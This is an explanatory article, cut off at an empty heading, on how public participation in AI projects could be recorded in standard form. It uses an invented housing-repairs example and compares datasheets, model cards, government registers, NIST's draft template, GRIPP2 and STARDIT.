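# Standardised records of public participation in AI projects

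## Public participation in AI projects and what a record of it would contain

In participatory AI, people outside the development team, usually those the system will affect, can influence its design, data, evaluation or oversight. This approach comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s as an attempt to give workers a say in the technology their employers were introducing. The idea reached machine learning late. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, found no consensus on minimum standards for assessing participatory projects.

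One case study is Masakhane, a grassroots community that works on language technology for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online. Members had no fixed roles, so the same person might supply sentences in their own language, check a model's translations and later help to build a model. They also voted on meeting agendas. Their machine translation project produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality), covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. The project is participatory because the speakers who supplied the data also decided what to work on and how.

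*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is the paper behind a public atlas of participatory AI projects. A project qualifies if it develops, deploys or maintains an AI system and has a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. User testing without that influence does not qualify, for example when a company watches twenty people use its chatbot and then moves a button. A tool that only helps people deliberate, such as a model that translates speeches at a public meeting, does not qualify unless the public also helped design or govern it. Because the mechanism must be documented, participation that nobody wrote up does not count.

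Other researchers define participation more broadly. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines how 37 projects, including ImageNet, found their participants. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million images that more than 49,000 crowdworkers helped to sort. Under Mushkani's test, people hired to check pictures against labels count as participants only if they could also influence a decision.

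### Why people want participation, and the charge of participation-washing

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that commercial priorities, such as customer value and compliance, drove most of the stakeholder involvement that practitioners reported. Developers rarely involve the general public. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) held 12 interviews about participation in commercial AI labs, and Kallina and colleagues summarise the result as good theoretical knowledge of participation but few actual instances of it.

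Public participation also has a scientific purpose, because outsiders can notice that a system measures the wrong thing. The researchers Megan Price and J. Nathan Matias argued this in a 2025 journal article. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), a summary from the human rights data group that Price directs, gives the example of members of the public who reviewed police records and recognised sexual assaults that might otherwise have been recorded as improper searches.

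Communities tend to have more specific goals. *FairFare* (2025) describes how labour organisations and researchers designed an audit of ride-hailing work together. The organisations wanted results they could use to draft transparency legislation. Birhane and colleagues recount that Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They then kept the recordings away from companies so that any technology built on them would benefit Māori directly.

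Public bodies look to participation for legitimacy and oversight. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 governmental, intergovernmental, civil society and multi-stakeholder organisations. They sorted the expected benefits of participation into five groups: a shift in decision power, better knowledge of the setting where a system will operate, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and public scrutiny. The EU AI Act also encourages stakeholders to participate in design, though only in general terms.

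Participation-washing means presenting a project as participatory when participants had little influence or gained little. The complaint starts from an imbalance, since a developer can often get what it wants from one afternoon's workshop and the participants usually cannot. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applied this criticism, already made in older fields, to machine learning. It argues that powerful agencies in international development had manufactured the consent of local communities, and that some cities had required workshops for planning permits but left experts free to ignore what people told them. It adds that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation that isn't called participation, such as labelling images or producing the movement data that Google Maps uses to predict traffic, often without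 consent or pay.

Birhane and colleagues extend the worry to projects that are participatory in good faith. They warn that companies with more data and computing power than Masakhane's volunteers could turn the volunteers' datasets into products and give nothing back, so even a well-run project could leave its participants in a weaker position than the firms that profit from their work.

It is hard to say how common participation-washing is. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, write that most participatory AI efforts end up performative, but they cite earlier critiques for this, including Sloane and colleagues, and give no count of their own. Kallina and colleagues cite firmer evidence from a review of 80 research articles, in which most projects involved stakeholders without giving them influence over core objectives. Judging whether a particular project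 is participation-washing requires knowing who took part, what changed because of them, and what they received, but published accounts often leave these facts out.

### The same project as a paragraph and as a record

Suppose that a city housing department builds a model to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. The project is invented, but a paper about it might contain a paragraph like this:

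> We developed the model in close collaboration with tenants. We worked with a local tenants' association to hold a series of co-design workshops, in which residents described their experience of the repairs service. Their feedback shaped the final system, and we compensated participants for their time.

Every sentence of that could be true. Here is the same project as a structured record:

| Field | Entry |
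|---|---|
| Who took part | 14 tenants, 3 repair caseworkers |
| Recruitment pathway | The department emailed two tenants' associations; one ran a notice in its newsletter |
| Refusals and gaps | The second association did not reply; the workshops had no interpreter, so tenants with little English stayed away |
| Contribution, problem formulation (March) | Tenants asked the department to treat damp and mould as urgent |
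| Decision influence | The department moved damp and mould from "routine" to "urgent" (minutes, 9 April) |
| Contribution, evaluation (September) | Tenants ranked 200 past requests to compare with the model's ranking, and asked for a way to appeal |
| Decision influence | None on appeals: the department declined, citing cost |
| Benefits promised | £40 per workshop; a yearly report to the association on waiting times |
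| Benefits delivered | The department paid everyone; 14 months after launch it has sent no report |

A participation record is a structured description of this kind, with the same fields for every project. Its schema is the list of fields and the kinds of value each can take. The table shows that the workshops changed one decision but not another, and that the association is still waiting for its report. Readers may not notice when a paragraph leaves out pay, but an empty cell beside "benefits delivered" is conspicuous, and a researcher can count such cells across a hundred projects. The same department wrote both the table and the paragraph, so the format does not make its account more honest.

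The public documents of real projects have similar gaps. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) checked the public documents of four participatory AI projects in urban planning for details precise enough to copy into a record. Three projects described how they recruited participants in that much detail, one stated its terms of payment, and none fully linked particular contributions to particular changes in the system. The sample is small and comes from one field. A team may also have paid people without reporting it, so the findings cover only what the projects documented.

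### Recruitment, contributions and benefits

Recruitment covers who took part, how the project found them and who is missing. Authors tend to report most on who took part. *Participatory design* (2024), a systematic review, found that 62 of the 88 articles that discussed recruitment concentrated on the characteristics of the participant pool. Kim and colleagues found that 17 of their 37 projects had documented recruitment for every stakeholder group, meaning every set of people with the same relation to the system, such as its users or the people it makes decisions about.

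Interviews with five researchers then revealed much that the published papers had left out, especially failures. One interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits, but none of them agreed to collaborate. Another interviewee had excluded an entire group because obstacles such as ethics review could have added years to the study. A team planning a similar project would want to know about both experiences, but a conventional methods section has no obvious place for them.

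An interviewee from a nonprofit suggested that people who decline to take part may distrust researchers and the institutions behind them. Birhane and colleagues observe that those missing from participatory projects are typically the worst-off, such as people with low literacy or no spare time. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues proposed a searchable database of participation failures that would acknowledge those who refuse to "get counted". It is awkward, however, to record a refusal without making an entry about the people who refused.

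A contribution is anything a participant gives a project, such as data, labels, criticism, local knowledge or a decision. The record needs to include the contribution's lifecycle stage, meaning the project phase in which it arrived, because timing limits what it can affect. Tenants who first see the repairs model when it is finished can comment on the screen layout but are unlikely to stop the project. Birhane and colleagues ask project teams, among other things, whether participants can challenge the product's existence and whether their input can reopen decisions from earlier phases.

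Decision influence, a documented change in a project's decisions that followed from participants' input, is harder to establish. The housing department might have reclassified damp and mould even without that input. Mushkani accepts this limit in the paper on urban projects, which proposes links showing what a system's maintainers *claim* to have changed in response to a contribution, with safeguards to make later rewriting detectable. These links don't prove cause, but they are more informative than a general statement such as "their feedback shaped the final system".

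Benefits may be pay, credit, skills, funding or a working tool, and they may go to participants, their organisations or somebody else. Entries should be dated because benefits can end. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use, because the researchers had moved to other universities or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. An entry written on the day of the handover would have shown a working tool. An entry about the tool alone would also have missed other benefits, since some partners gained funding, better data collection or more standing with governments. The invented record therefore has separate rows for promised and delivered benefits. Birhane and colleagues warn that some gains, such as a sense of empowerment or a new network of contacts, develop slowly and are hard to measure.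 A record will therefore tend to include the £40 payment but omit these gains.

### What the record is for

The right form for each field in a record depends on who will use it. Kim and colleagues mainly want to help other teams learn, so they ask researchers to record which relationships led to a partnership, how the team resolved conflicts, where the money came from and which approaches failed. Most of this information is narrative and depends on researchers being candid.

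Mushkani's atlas covers 131 projects and is meant for comparing them. Each entry gives at least the lifecycle stage, the groups or organisations that took part, the decisions they influenced and the mechanism that carried their input into those decisions. Fixed categories make it possible to count projects but leave out most of what happened in each one. The categories also have to fit very different projects. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) named among the projects that inspired them Turkopticon, through which workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform rate the people who hire them, and MindBench, which involves people with experience of mental illness in evaluating language models.

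Outsiders need evidence they can check to hold a project to account. Mushkani's paper on urban projects gives the example of a consultation where participants notice that AI-generated street designs omit continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The record would contain their complaint, the developers' fix and a repeatable test. If a later version of the model failed the test, a steward (a person or organisation authorised to act for the community) could call for a pause in that use of the system. Mushkani has specified this arrangement but has not reported a long-term trial of it in a public body.

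These purposes conflict even over a small item like the email that the second tenants' association never answered. Another housing department would learn most from a few frank sentences about why it went unanswered. For a comparison, "one of two organisations responded" is enough. An auditor wants the email and its date. But a department expecting an audit has reason to leave out the frank sentences. Mushkani acknowledges that traceability can also hurt participants if it exposes who made a complaint.

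Proposals for such records take five forms. The first and most modest adds questions about participation to documents that developers already write, chiefly datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and uses, and model cards, which do the same for a trained model. The second borrows reporting standards from health research and public deliberation, where people have been documenting participation for longer. The third gathers entries from many projects in a dedicated database. Mushkani's atlas does this, and Kim and colleagues have begun to do it for recruitment with a preliminary database called ParticipAIte. The fourth, the Participation Ledger, is the scheme behind the wheelchair-path example and would link each contribution to the changes and tests that followed from it. The fifth gives communities control over what anyone records about them and who may read it, for much the same reason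 that the Māori speakers kept their recordings.

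## Adding participation to datasheets, model cards and public registers

Adding questions about participation to existing documents is probably the easiest way to record it. Datasheets, model cards and the registers in which some governments list their algorithms already have people assigned to write them and readers who expect them, although the answers often lack detail.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* and tried out its questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. They concluded that people would probably write datasheets only if the work fitted into what their teams already did. Adding two or three questions about participation to a datasheet would avoid having to work a separate form into teams' routines from scratch.

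Datasheets and model cards can also reach people who reuse a dataset or model. Suppose that the housing department from the earlier example publishes the 200 repair requests that its tenants ranked, and another city trains a model on them. The second city's developers may never find the department's report on its workshops, but the datasheet arrives in the same download. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that a model's documentation point to the documentation of each dataset behind it and note only what has changed. Readers of the second city's model documentation would then be able to find the datasheet too.

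The questions can also help teams plan. Gebru and colleagues advise teams to read all of them before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. For example, a department that learns in February that it will be asked about interpreters can hire one for its March workshop.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) offers a precedent for extending datasheets. It found that they already covered some of what a security reviewer needs and that a few extra questions would supply the rest. Documenting participation would probably require more new questions, because the existing ones cover people mainly as sources of data or as hired labour.

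### Datasheets, data statements and the people who label data

A datasheet's seven groups of questions run from why the dataset was created to how it will be maintained. Creators state who made the dataset, on whose behalf and who funded it. They also answer "Who was involved in the data collection process" and "how were they compensated". If the dataset relates to people, further questions include "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" and whether those individuals can later revoke their consent. No question covers how the creators found the data collectors, or whether the collectors could object to anything.

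*MoCa* (2023), which compares the causal and moral judgements of language models with those of humans, includes a completed example. It reports a payment of $2,500 to workers on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, for 205 hours of annotation (adding labels or notes to data). That is about $12 an hour, which a reader can compare with a minimum wage. The pay question does not cover whether the workers thought the task made sense.

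The hourly rate can overstate what workers earn. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that crowdworkers spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every hour of paid work. If that held for the Prolific workers, their $12 an hour would be a little over $9. The same report found that 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid, which is a good reason to record what a project paid as well as what it offered.

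Details of participation are hard to recover later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the datasheet for machine translation so that experts could describe datasets made by others. It dropped the question about who collected the data and what they were paid, because publishers of datasets rarely supply that information. An extended datasheet would therefore work best if the original team filled it in during the project.

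Data statements do a similar job for language data, with more attention to the people behind it. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman were concerned about developers who use data from one population to build technology for another. The *datastatement template* for their first version lists speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status. It also includes the question "What are the demographic characteristics of the annotators and annotation guideline developers?" Including guideline developers is useful because whoever writes the labelling instructions decides what counts as, say, an insult. But demographics don't show how people came to be involved. Twelve teenage speakers of a language might be volunteers who helped plan the dataset, or strangers whose posts somebody scraped.

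The current, third version of data statements comes closer to recording participation. It grew out of McMillan-Major's doctoral research on what dataset documentation could learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, instruct dataset creators to consult communities early about which demographic categories are appropriate, and to ask community partners how they want credit for their work, which for some communities means coauthorship. They also suggest acknowledging advice on local knowledge and reviews of materials, contributions that a list of annotators would leave out. When information is missing, writers should say so.

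CrowdWorkSheets has the most detailed questions about selecting and paying people, though only for annotators whom a project hires online. Díaz and colleagues wanted to counter the assumption that crowdworkers are interchangeable. The selection questions include "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?" and, about the communities that a model may affect, "Are these communities represented in your annotator pool?" Developers also state how much they paid annotators, any standard they used to set that amount, and whether annotators can withdraw their data.

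One of their questions comes close to covering decision influence. After describing how annotators could communicate with the team, developers answer "How did this channel of communication influence the annotation process and/or resulting annotations?" In the paper's hypothetical example, a team wants to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It selects annotators who have experienced online harassment, invites comments on unclear instructions during small pilot studies, and then picks the wording that caused the least confusion. The annotators' comments thus helped to settle the instructions, but the team had already chosen the tweets, the four-point scale and the purpose of the dataset.

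Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed *Data Cards*, a shorter and more visual format, at a large technology company. They made 22 cards with 12 teams over two years and produced an adaptable template with 31 topics. The cards summarise where data came from, how people collected and annotated it, and why the team made its choices.

Data Cards are intended for people who review a dataset or decide how to use it, and who can get technical help if they need it. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a different kind of document for people who only use the resulting products, which is reasonable given their finding that non-technical readers found transparency documents opaque. But this is a drawback for a participation record, because tenants who want to check a department's account of their workshops are not the readers for whom a Data Card works best.

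### Model cards, registers and official templates

Model cards contain less about people than any of the dataset documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups or conditions for which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper leaves annotators' identity, instructions and pay to the dataset's documentation. Its closest equivalent to a question about participation is a suggestion, under ethical considerations, that developers might mention "testing with a specific community".

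"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card compares the classifier's first version with its fifth. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem that some users had also noticed, and the fifth gave more equitable results. The card's charts show the improvement, but the card does not mention that users had reported the problem.

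Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would read its card and use it to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than those affected. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, which is true of any participation record as well.

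The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that public bodies fill in about the algorithmic tools they use. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs it and publishes the completed records. It became compulsory for central government in 2024, according to Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a December 2024 policy sets out which organisations and tools the requirement covers, and the standard is only recommended for the wider public sector. GDS's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the service analysed published records to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust.

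These records most clearly identify the people responsible for the tool. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* has fields for the organisation, the team, the senior official responsible and any outside supplier. It also has fields for the tool's expected benefits, the alternatives considered and how the public can appeal. If a housing department's tenants had proposed something simpler than a model, the department could mention it under alternatives, but the form would not prompt it to say who suggested it.

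The EU's template, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is narrower and concerns the data behind general-purpose AI models, such as those that run chatbots. Under the AI Act, developers have had to publish a summary of training content for new models since August 2025 and have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. They name the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, and state whether they trained on data from their own users. The summary mainly helps copyright holders and others who want to exercise legal rights over the data. The template has no field for how developers recruited or paid the people who labelled the data.

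NIST's draft, AI 300-1, is the most detailed of the official templates and the least settled. NIST published it in July 2026, accepted comments until 16 September, and describes the next revision as "possibly final". The text will then go to the committees that write international standards, which could change it considerably. Its use would be voluntary.

The basic NIST template requires only enough information to identify the dataset or model. A longer default version for datasets also has fields for annotators, consent and funding, but developers can leave all three empty and still conform. No field covers how a developer found its annotators or what it paid them, and the "Payments" field is about fees for using the dataset. The drafters certainly know of these issues, since one of them, Amironesei, also co-wrote CrowdWorkSheets.

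The draft's general guidance covers participation more fully than its fields do. Amironesei and Dunietz list recruitment among the procedures that a developer may need to document to earn trust. They also recommend inviting readers to comment on the documentation, then explaining "what input was received, how it was or was not acted upon" and why. This is very close to a decision influence field, but it applies to the documentation rather than the AI system.

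The table compares what each document covers. "Recruitment" here means how a project found people, which is different from how it sampled its data.

| Document | Recruitment | Contributions | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who collected the data, but not how the creators found them | Collecting data | Pay for collectors |
| Data statement (version 3) | Demographics of language users and annotators | Language data, annotation, local knowledge, reviews | Credit in the form that partners prefer |
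| CrowdWorkSheets | How the team chose annotators, and whether they include affected communities | Labels, and the effect of annotators' feedback | Pay, and the standard behind it |
| Data Card | Varies, because teams adapt the questions | Collection and annotation methods | Varies, because teams adapt the questions |
| Model card | None | Optional mention of testing with a community | None; annotators' pay belongs in the dataset's documentation |
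| UK register | No dedicated field | No dedicated field, though "alternatives" could hold a suggestion | Expected benefits of the tool, not of taking part |
| EU training-data summary | None | Whether the developer trained on its users' data | None |
| NIST draft (default version) | None | Role of annotators; optional mention of feedback behind an update | None |

Datasheets, model cards and public registers cover data and labels better than any other contribution, and pay for hired workers better than any other benefit. A community that contributed a criticism or a veto would struggle to find a place to record it. Combining the strongest questions from each document would help, and might be enough for a project whose only participants were annotators.

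### Participation that leaves no dataset or model

Each of these documents describes a dataset, a model or a tool, and adding more questions can't change that. Participation often matters most before the dataset, model or tool exists, or concerns something around it.

Datasheets and model cards can hold only part of the housing project's participation record. The tenants' ranking of past requests fits easily in a datasheet. A model card could list damp and mould as urgent, but it has no standard section for who asked for that. The tenants' request for a way to appeal was about the repairs service, so it belongs to neither the dataset nor the model, and the same is true of the yearly report that never arrived.

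Suppose the tenants had argued in March that the department should drop the planned model and hire two more caseworkers, and the department had agreed. The tenants would have had about as much influence as participants can have, but there would be no dataset or model, and so no document to record it. A researcher who studied participation by collecting model cards would miss projects that participants had stopped, and so would underestimate what participation can do.

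Some existing fields leave some room to record participation. Datasheets include the question "For what purpose was the dataset created?", and a conscientious team could explain there that residents chose the purpose. The "alternatives" field in the UK register could be used in a similar way. But a team can answer either fully without mentioning who took part in the decision, and neither would be filled in unless the project had produced something.

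Documentation of whole AI systems would have room for the appeal process, but it would not cover the model that the tenants persuaded the department not to build. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), which preceded the current draft, reported substantial interest in covering systems. But NIST confined the standard to datasets and models, saying that researchers have studied system documentation less and organisations have less practice with it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, urged NIST to give clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July 2026 draft still leaves systems to future work.

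Documentation that travels with a dataset or model can also mislead readers about products built from it. For example, a company might train a commercial product on a dataset from Masakhane's volunteers. The dataset's documentation might truthfully describe how African-language speakers ran the original project. The company could then cite this documentation to make its product look participatory, even though those speakers had no say in the product.

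### A participation section that several documents could share

The natural solution is to describe participation once, for the whole project, and link to that description from everything the project produces. The housing department would publish a short, dated page with a permanent web address. The datasheet, the model card and the public register entry would each include a one-line link to it. A project with one dataset and two models would then need one account of its workshops instead of three, which would also keep anyone from counting the same fourteen tenants three times.

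Under the NIST draft, a field may contain a reference to another document, and anyone may write a "profile", a set of extra fields and requirements for a particular context. A tenants' federation, for example, could publish a participation profile without asking NIST. A developer that claimed to follow the profile would have to fill in every compulsory field. No developer has to make that claim, so the profile would have force only if a funder or public buyer insisted on it.

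The following section is an illustration, not a published standard. Its questions avoid yes-or-no answers where possible, as Gebru and colleagues recommend.

1. What had the project already decided when it first invited people from outside the team, and could they still have stopped it?
2. Which groups will the system affect, which of them did the project invite, by what route, and who took the first step?
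3. How many people from each group took part at each stage, and did they speak for themselves or for an organisation?
4. Who declined, left or could not attend, and what reasons did they agree to share?
5. What did participants contribute at each stage, including criticism and local knowledge?
6. Which decisions changed after their input, and where can a reader see the evidence?
7. Which of their requests did the project turn down, and why?
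8. What pay, credit or other benefits did the project promise, to whom, and what had it delivered by the date of this entry?
9. Which datasets, models and services does this account cover, and which later uses did participants agree to?
10. Who wrote these answers, which participants checked them, and how can participants correct them?

The first question lets the record cover problem formulation and a refusal to build. Question 7 would record the rejected request for appeals, and question 8 would record the missing yearly report. Question 9 would prevent a company that reused the data from implying that the original participants had approved its product. Questions 2, 5 and 8 overlap with existing documents, so a team could copy some answers from them.

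However, teams may skip the questions if they are all in one place. An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams were likely to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so they removed the section and spread the questions across the stages of making a dataset. This finding came from working with teams, not from a controlled test, but it is the most relevant evidence available, and a section headed "Participation" looks just as easy to skip. It would probably be better to leave questions about pay, consent and the choice of annotators where datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets already put them, and to keep the linked page for matters not recorded elsewhere, such as refusals, rejected requests and promises.

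The link also doesn't help with the project that tenants stopped, because there would be no datasheet or model card to link from. The department could still publish the page, but writing it would be nobody's routine job, another city wouldn't receive it with a download, and few people would know to look for it. The record of a stopped project needs to be published somewhere else, such as on a funder's website or in a database of projects.

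## Borrowing standards from health research and public deliberation

Health researchers have been trying to standardise their reports of public involvement since at least 2011, and people who study or organise public deliberation describe their cases in a shared online format. AI projects could adopt one of these formats instead of inventing another. Patients and researchers have already argued over what the health formats should contain, and a housing department that used one could compare its workshops with a hospital's. A new format might also go unused. Health research alone has more than 60 tools for supporting or reporting involvement. Most of them have no users beyond the groups that developed them, according to *Standardised data on initiatives* (Nunn, Shafee and colleagues, 2022).

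Some AI projects are also health projects. *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-Multiply, which uses AI and routine health data to study people with several long-term conditions. A team like this will probably report its public involvement in a health format anyway, so a separate AI format would add to its paperwork.

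The main candidates are GRIPP2, for published studies; STARDIT, for almost any organised activity; and Participedia, for democratic processes such as citizens' assemblies. None of them is specifically for software that keeps changing after public participation ends, which explains most of their gaps.

### GRIPP2, a checklist for research papers

GRIPP2 is a checklist for people writing up health research that involved patients or the public. Here, "involved" means that members of the public carried out the research or worked on it with the researchers. Someone who only takes the drug in a clinical trial does not count. In the housing example, GRIPP2 would cover the tenants who helped to choose the repair categories, but not those whose old repair requests became training data.

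In *GRIPP2 reporting checklists*, Staniszewska, Brett and colleagues (2017) revised an earlier checklist that had relied on literature reviews without wider consultation. They ran a Delphi survey, in which the same people answer several rounds of questionnaires to find out where they agree. The survey began with 143 researchers, funders, patients, carers and editors, of whom 112 answered the third round. Respondents scored each item from 1 to 10, and an item went into the checklist if its median score reached 8 in two rounds. A one-day meeting of 25 people, eight of them patients or carers, then discussed seven borderline items.

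Many respondents thought the full checklist suited papers about involvement itself, but wanted something shorter for papers where involvement was secondary. The checklist therefore has a long form with 34 items and a short form with five. The table applies the short form to the fictional housing project.

| Item | What authors report | What the housing department might write |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Why they involved people | To learn which repairs tenants consider urgent |
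| Methods | How they involved people | Workshops in March and September with 14 tenants |
| Results | What came of the involvement, good and bad | Damp and mould became "urgent"; the department refused an appeals process |
| Discussion | How far involvement influenced the study overall | Tenants changed one category but not the service around the model |
| Reflections | What went well and what did not, so that others can learn | One association never replied, and the workshops had no interpreter |

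The reflections item is probably the most useful to borrow, because it gives papers a regular place to report failures like those Kim and colleagues uncovered in interviews. However, none of the five items would prompt the department to mention the £40 payments or the yearly report it never sent.

The long form covers timing better, because authors describe how they involved people at each stage of the study. They also report effects on the people involved, how they measured those effects, and any information on costs. But it is a form for academics, with five items on theory and only one for describing the people who took part. Staniszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote GRIPP2 in the language of research and that patients need their own version. They had not yet tested how easy it was to use.

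GRIPP2 lets authors decide what to write under each item, so completed forms vary widely. *Patient and public involvement workshop to shape artificial intelligence-supported connected asthma self-management* (2024) includes a completed short form in which every entry is a page reference, such as "Result section (page 6–8)". Readers have to turn to those pages to learn that seven public contributors took part, that the organisers ran four sessions because no single time suited everyone, and that all participants received the report to check its conclusions. Researchers could not use forms like this one to compare projects without also reading each paper.

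Staniszewska and colleagues filled in the short form much more fully for their own project. Three patient partners on the research team helped to recruit 60 of the 143 survey respondents, and patients pressed for items on the context and process of involvement. The researchers also acknowledged that patients had little say over the survey method, because it came from EQUATOR, a network that promotes guidelines for reporting health research. It is useful for a participation record to include such limits on participants' influence.

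The checklist itself has drawn objections. Scholz and Bevan (2021), in *Toward more mindful reporting of patient and public involvement in healthcare*, found it divisive to fill in GRIPP2 for a paper with a service user among its authors, since the other authors' involvement did not require a checklist. The same problem would arise at Masakhane, where members have no fixed roles and somebody would have to decide which of them were "the public". Scholz and Bevan also point out that checklists do nothing about tokenism or unequal power. *Involving a black woman patient and public involvement group in maternal health* (2026) used the long form as a framework for reflection, and noted that GRIPP2 was not designed to fully cover the ethics of working with communities that research has historically excluded.

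A paper also cannot easily record events that happen after its publication. Staniszewska and colleagues suggest that researchers can use GRIPP2 to plan involvement as well as to report it, although *Frameworks for supporting patient and public involvement in research* (2019) classes it as a retrospective tool modelled on clinical trials. Either way, a paper published two months after the repairs model's launch could include the promise of a yearly update to tenants but not the department's failure to send one.

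Reporting standards in health research have begun to cover AI directly. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a reporting guideline for models that predict patients' health risks, applies to machine learning and includes an item on patient and public involvement. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (2026) links three examples of participatory methods to parts of that guideline, as a starting point for further work. Researchers may still ignore the item. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* (2026) found no mention of patient and public involvement in eight of nine studies.

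Some of those eight studies may have involved nobody, but a reader can't tell. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends that authors who did not involve patients or the public say so and explain why. An AI participation record could adopt the same rule, which would add only a sentence or two.

### STARDIT, a record of who did what

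STARDIT (Standardised Data on Initiatives) is an online form and a public collection of completed reports. An "initiative" can be almost any collective activity. In *STARDIT and Wikimedia Australia*, Nunn and Spry list a clinical trial, a community arts project and a car as possible subjects. A report describes an activity and doesn't require a dataset, model or paper, so it could cover the housing project even if tenants had persuaded the department not to build anything.

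A report starts with the initiative's name, place, purpose, methods, funding and the organisations behind it. The author also states whether the work is planned, under way or finished. In Nunn and colleagues' design, authors give their names so that somebody is accountable for the contents. Editors can hide a name from the public version if publishing it would put the person at risk.

The next part concerns people. For each person or group, the author enters:

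- who they were and how many took part;
- which tasks they did, and by what method, such as a group discussion or a document review;
- how the project recruited them and communicated with them;
- the stage at which they were involved;
- any financial, professional or personal interest they had in the outcome.

The record uses these same fields for professional researchers and members of the public. The housing department would list its data scientists beside the tenants, which largely avoids Scholz and Bevan's complaint about singling people out. It would also list the interests of everyone involved, such as a supplier's hope of selling the model elsewhere or a tenant's wait for a repair.

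The author then describes what changed because these people took part, what helped or hindered them, and what the initiative produced. Other fields record who measured the effects and who chose the measures. The record also covers who owns the initiative's data, how it is licensed and who decides on access, with separate questions for Indigenous data.

Several of the most useful fields are optional. According to STARDIT's *form mapping*, a minimum report must include who was involved, their tasks, their interests and the outcome of their involvement, but the fields for recruitment, compensation and stage can be left empty. The housing department could therefore leave out the newsletter notice, the £40 and the workshop dates and still meet the minimum.

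A team can publish a STARDIT report while planning a project and update it through to evaluation. Nunn and colleagues also developed a way to record people's preferences beforehand. A charity for people with a rare disease used it to find out how members wanted to be involved in research. Members preferred online discussion, and the charity's STARDIT report records that their involvement influenced its later plans. If the housing department had done the same in February, it might have heard about the need for an interpreter in time.

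In the 2022 design, editors would review each update and keep the earlier versions. According to STARDIT's *Standardised Data on Initiatives*, anyone with a free Wikimedia account can create or edit a report on the present site, and people who check a report can add themselves to it as validators. Authors and validators can state whether they are affiliated with the initiative. The tenants' association could therefore add, without the department's permission, that the yearly report never arrived. Under GRIPP2, participants can add their own account only if they are among the paper's authors.

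The 2022 version accepted only information that was already public elsewhere. It would have excluded a manager's spoken promise in a workshop or an unanswered email, unless someone had published an account of it.

STARDIT relies on Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit, to make its terms work across languages. Each concept has an entry with definitions and links to related concepts. The entry for "patient" had definitions in 55 languages when Nunn and colleagues wrote. If a team in Brazil and a team in Indonesia both link to it, software can match their reports without translating them. Contributors can also define missing terms, such as "biobank participant", for others to refine and translate.

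The system is less precise about participation than this suggests, because the form mapping gives the same Wikidata code to methods of recruitment, methods of involvement and modes of communication. A program searching the coded data for recruitment methods would also find video calls and document reviews.

More than 100 people from several disciplines and countries have helped design STARDIT since 2019, including cancer patients, people with rare diseases and Indigenous people from Australia and Indonesia. Between February and May 2021, 27 people sent 144 comments and corrections. Nunn and colleagues acknowledge that they had no formal budget, which limited their ability to involve people who could not afford to work for free.

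STARDIT still depends on donated work. Science for All, an Australian charity that Nunn directs, hosts the design process without charge, and Wikimedia Australia does the same for the data and the website. The reports used to be on Wikispore, an experimental Wikimedia site whose *STARDIT* page is now an archive that directs visitors to the new address.

### STARDIT and AI projects

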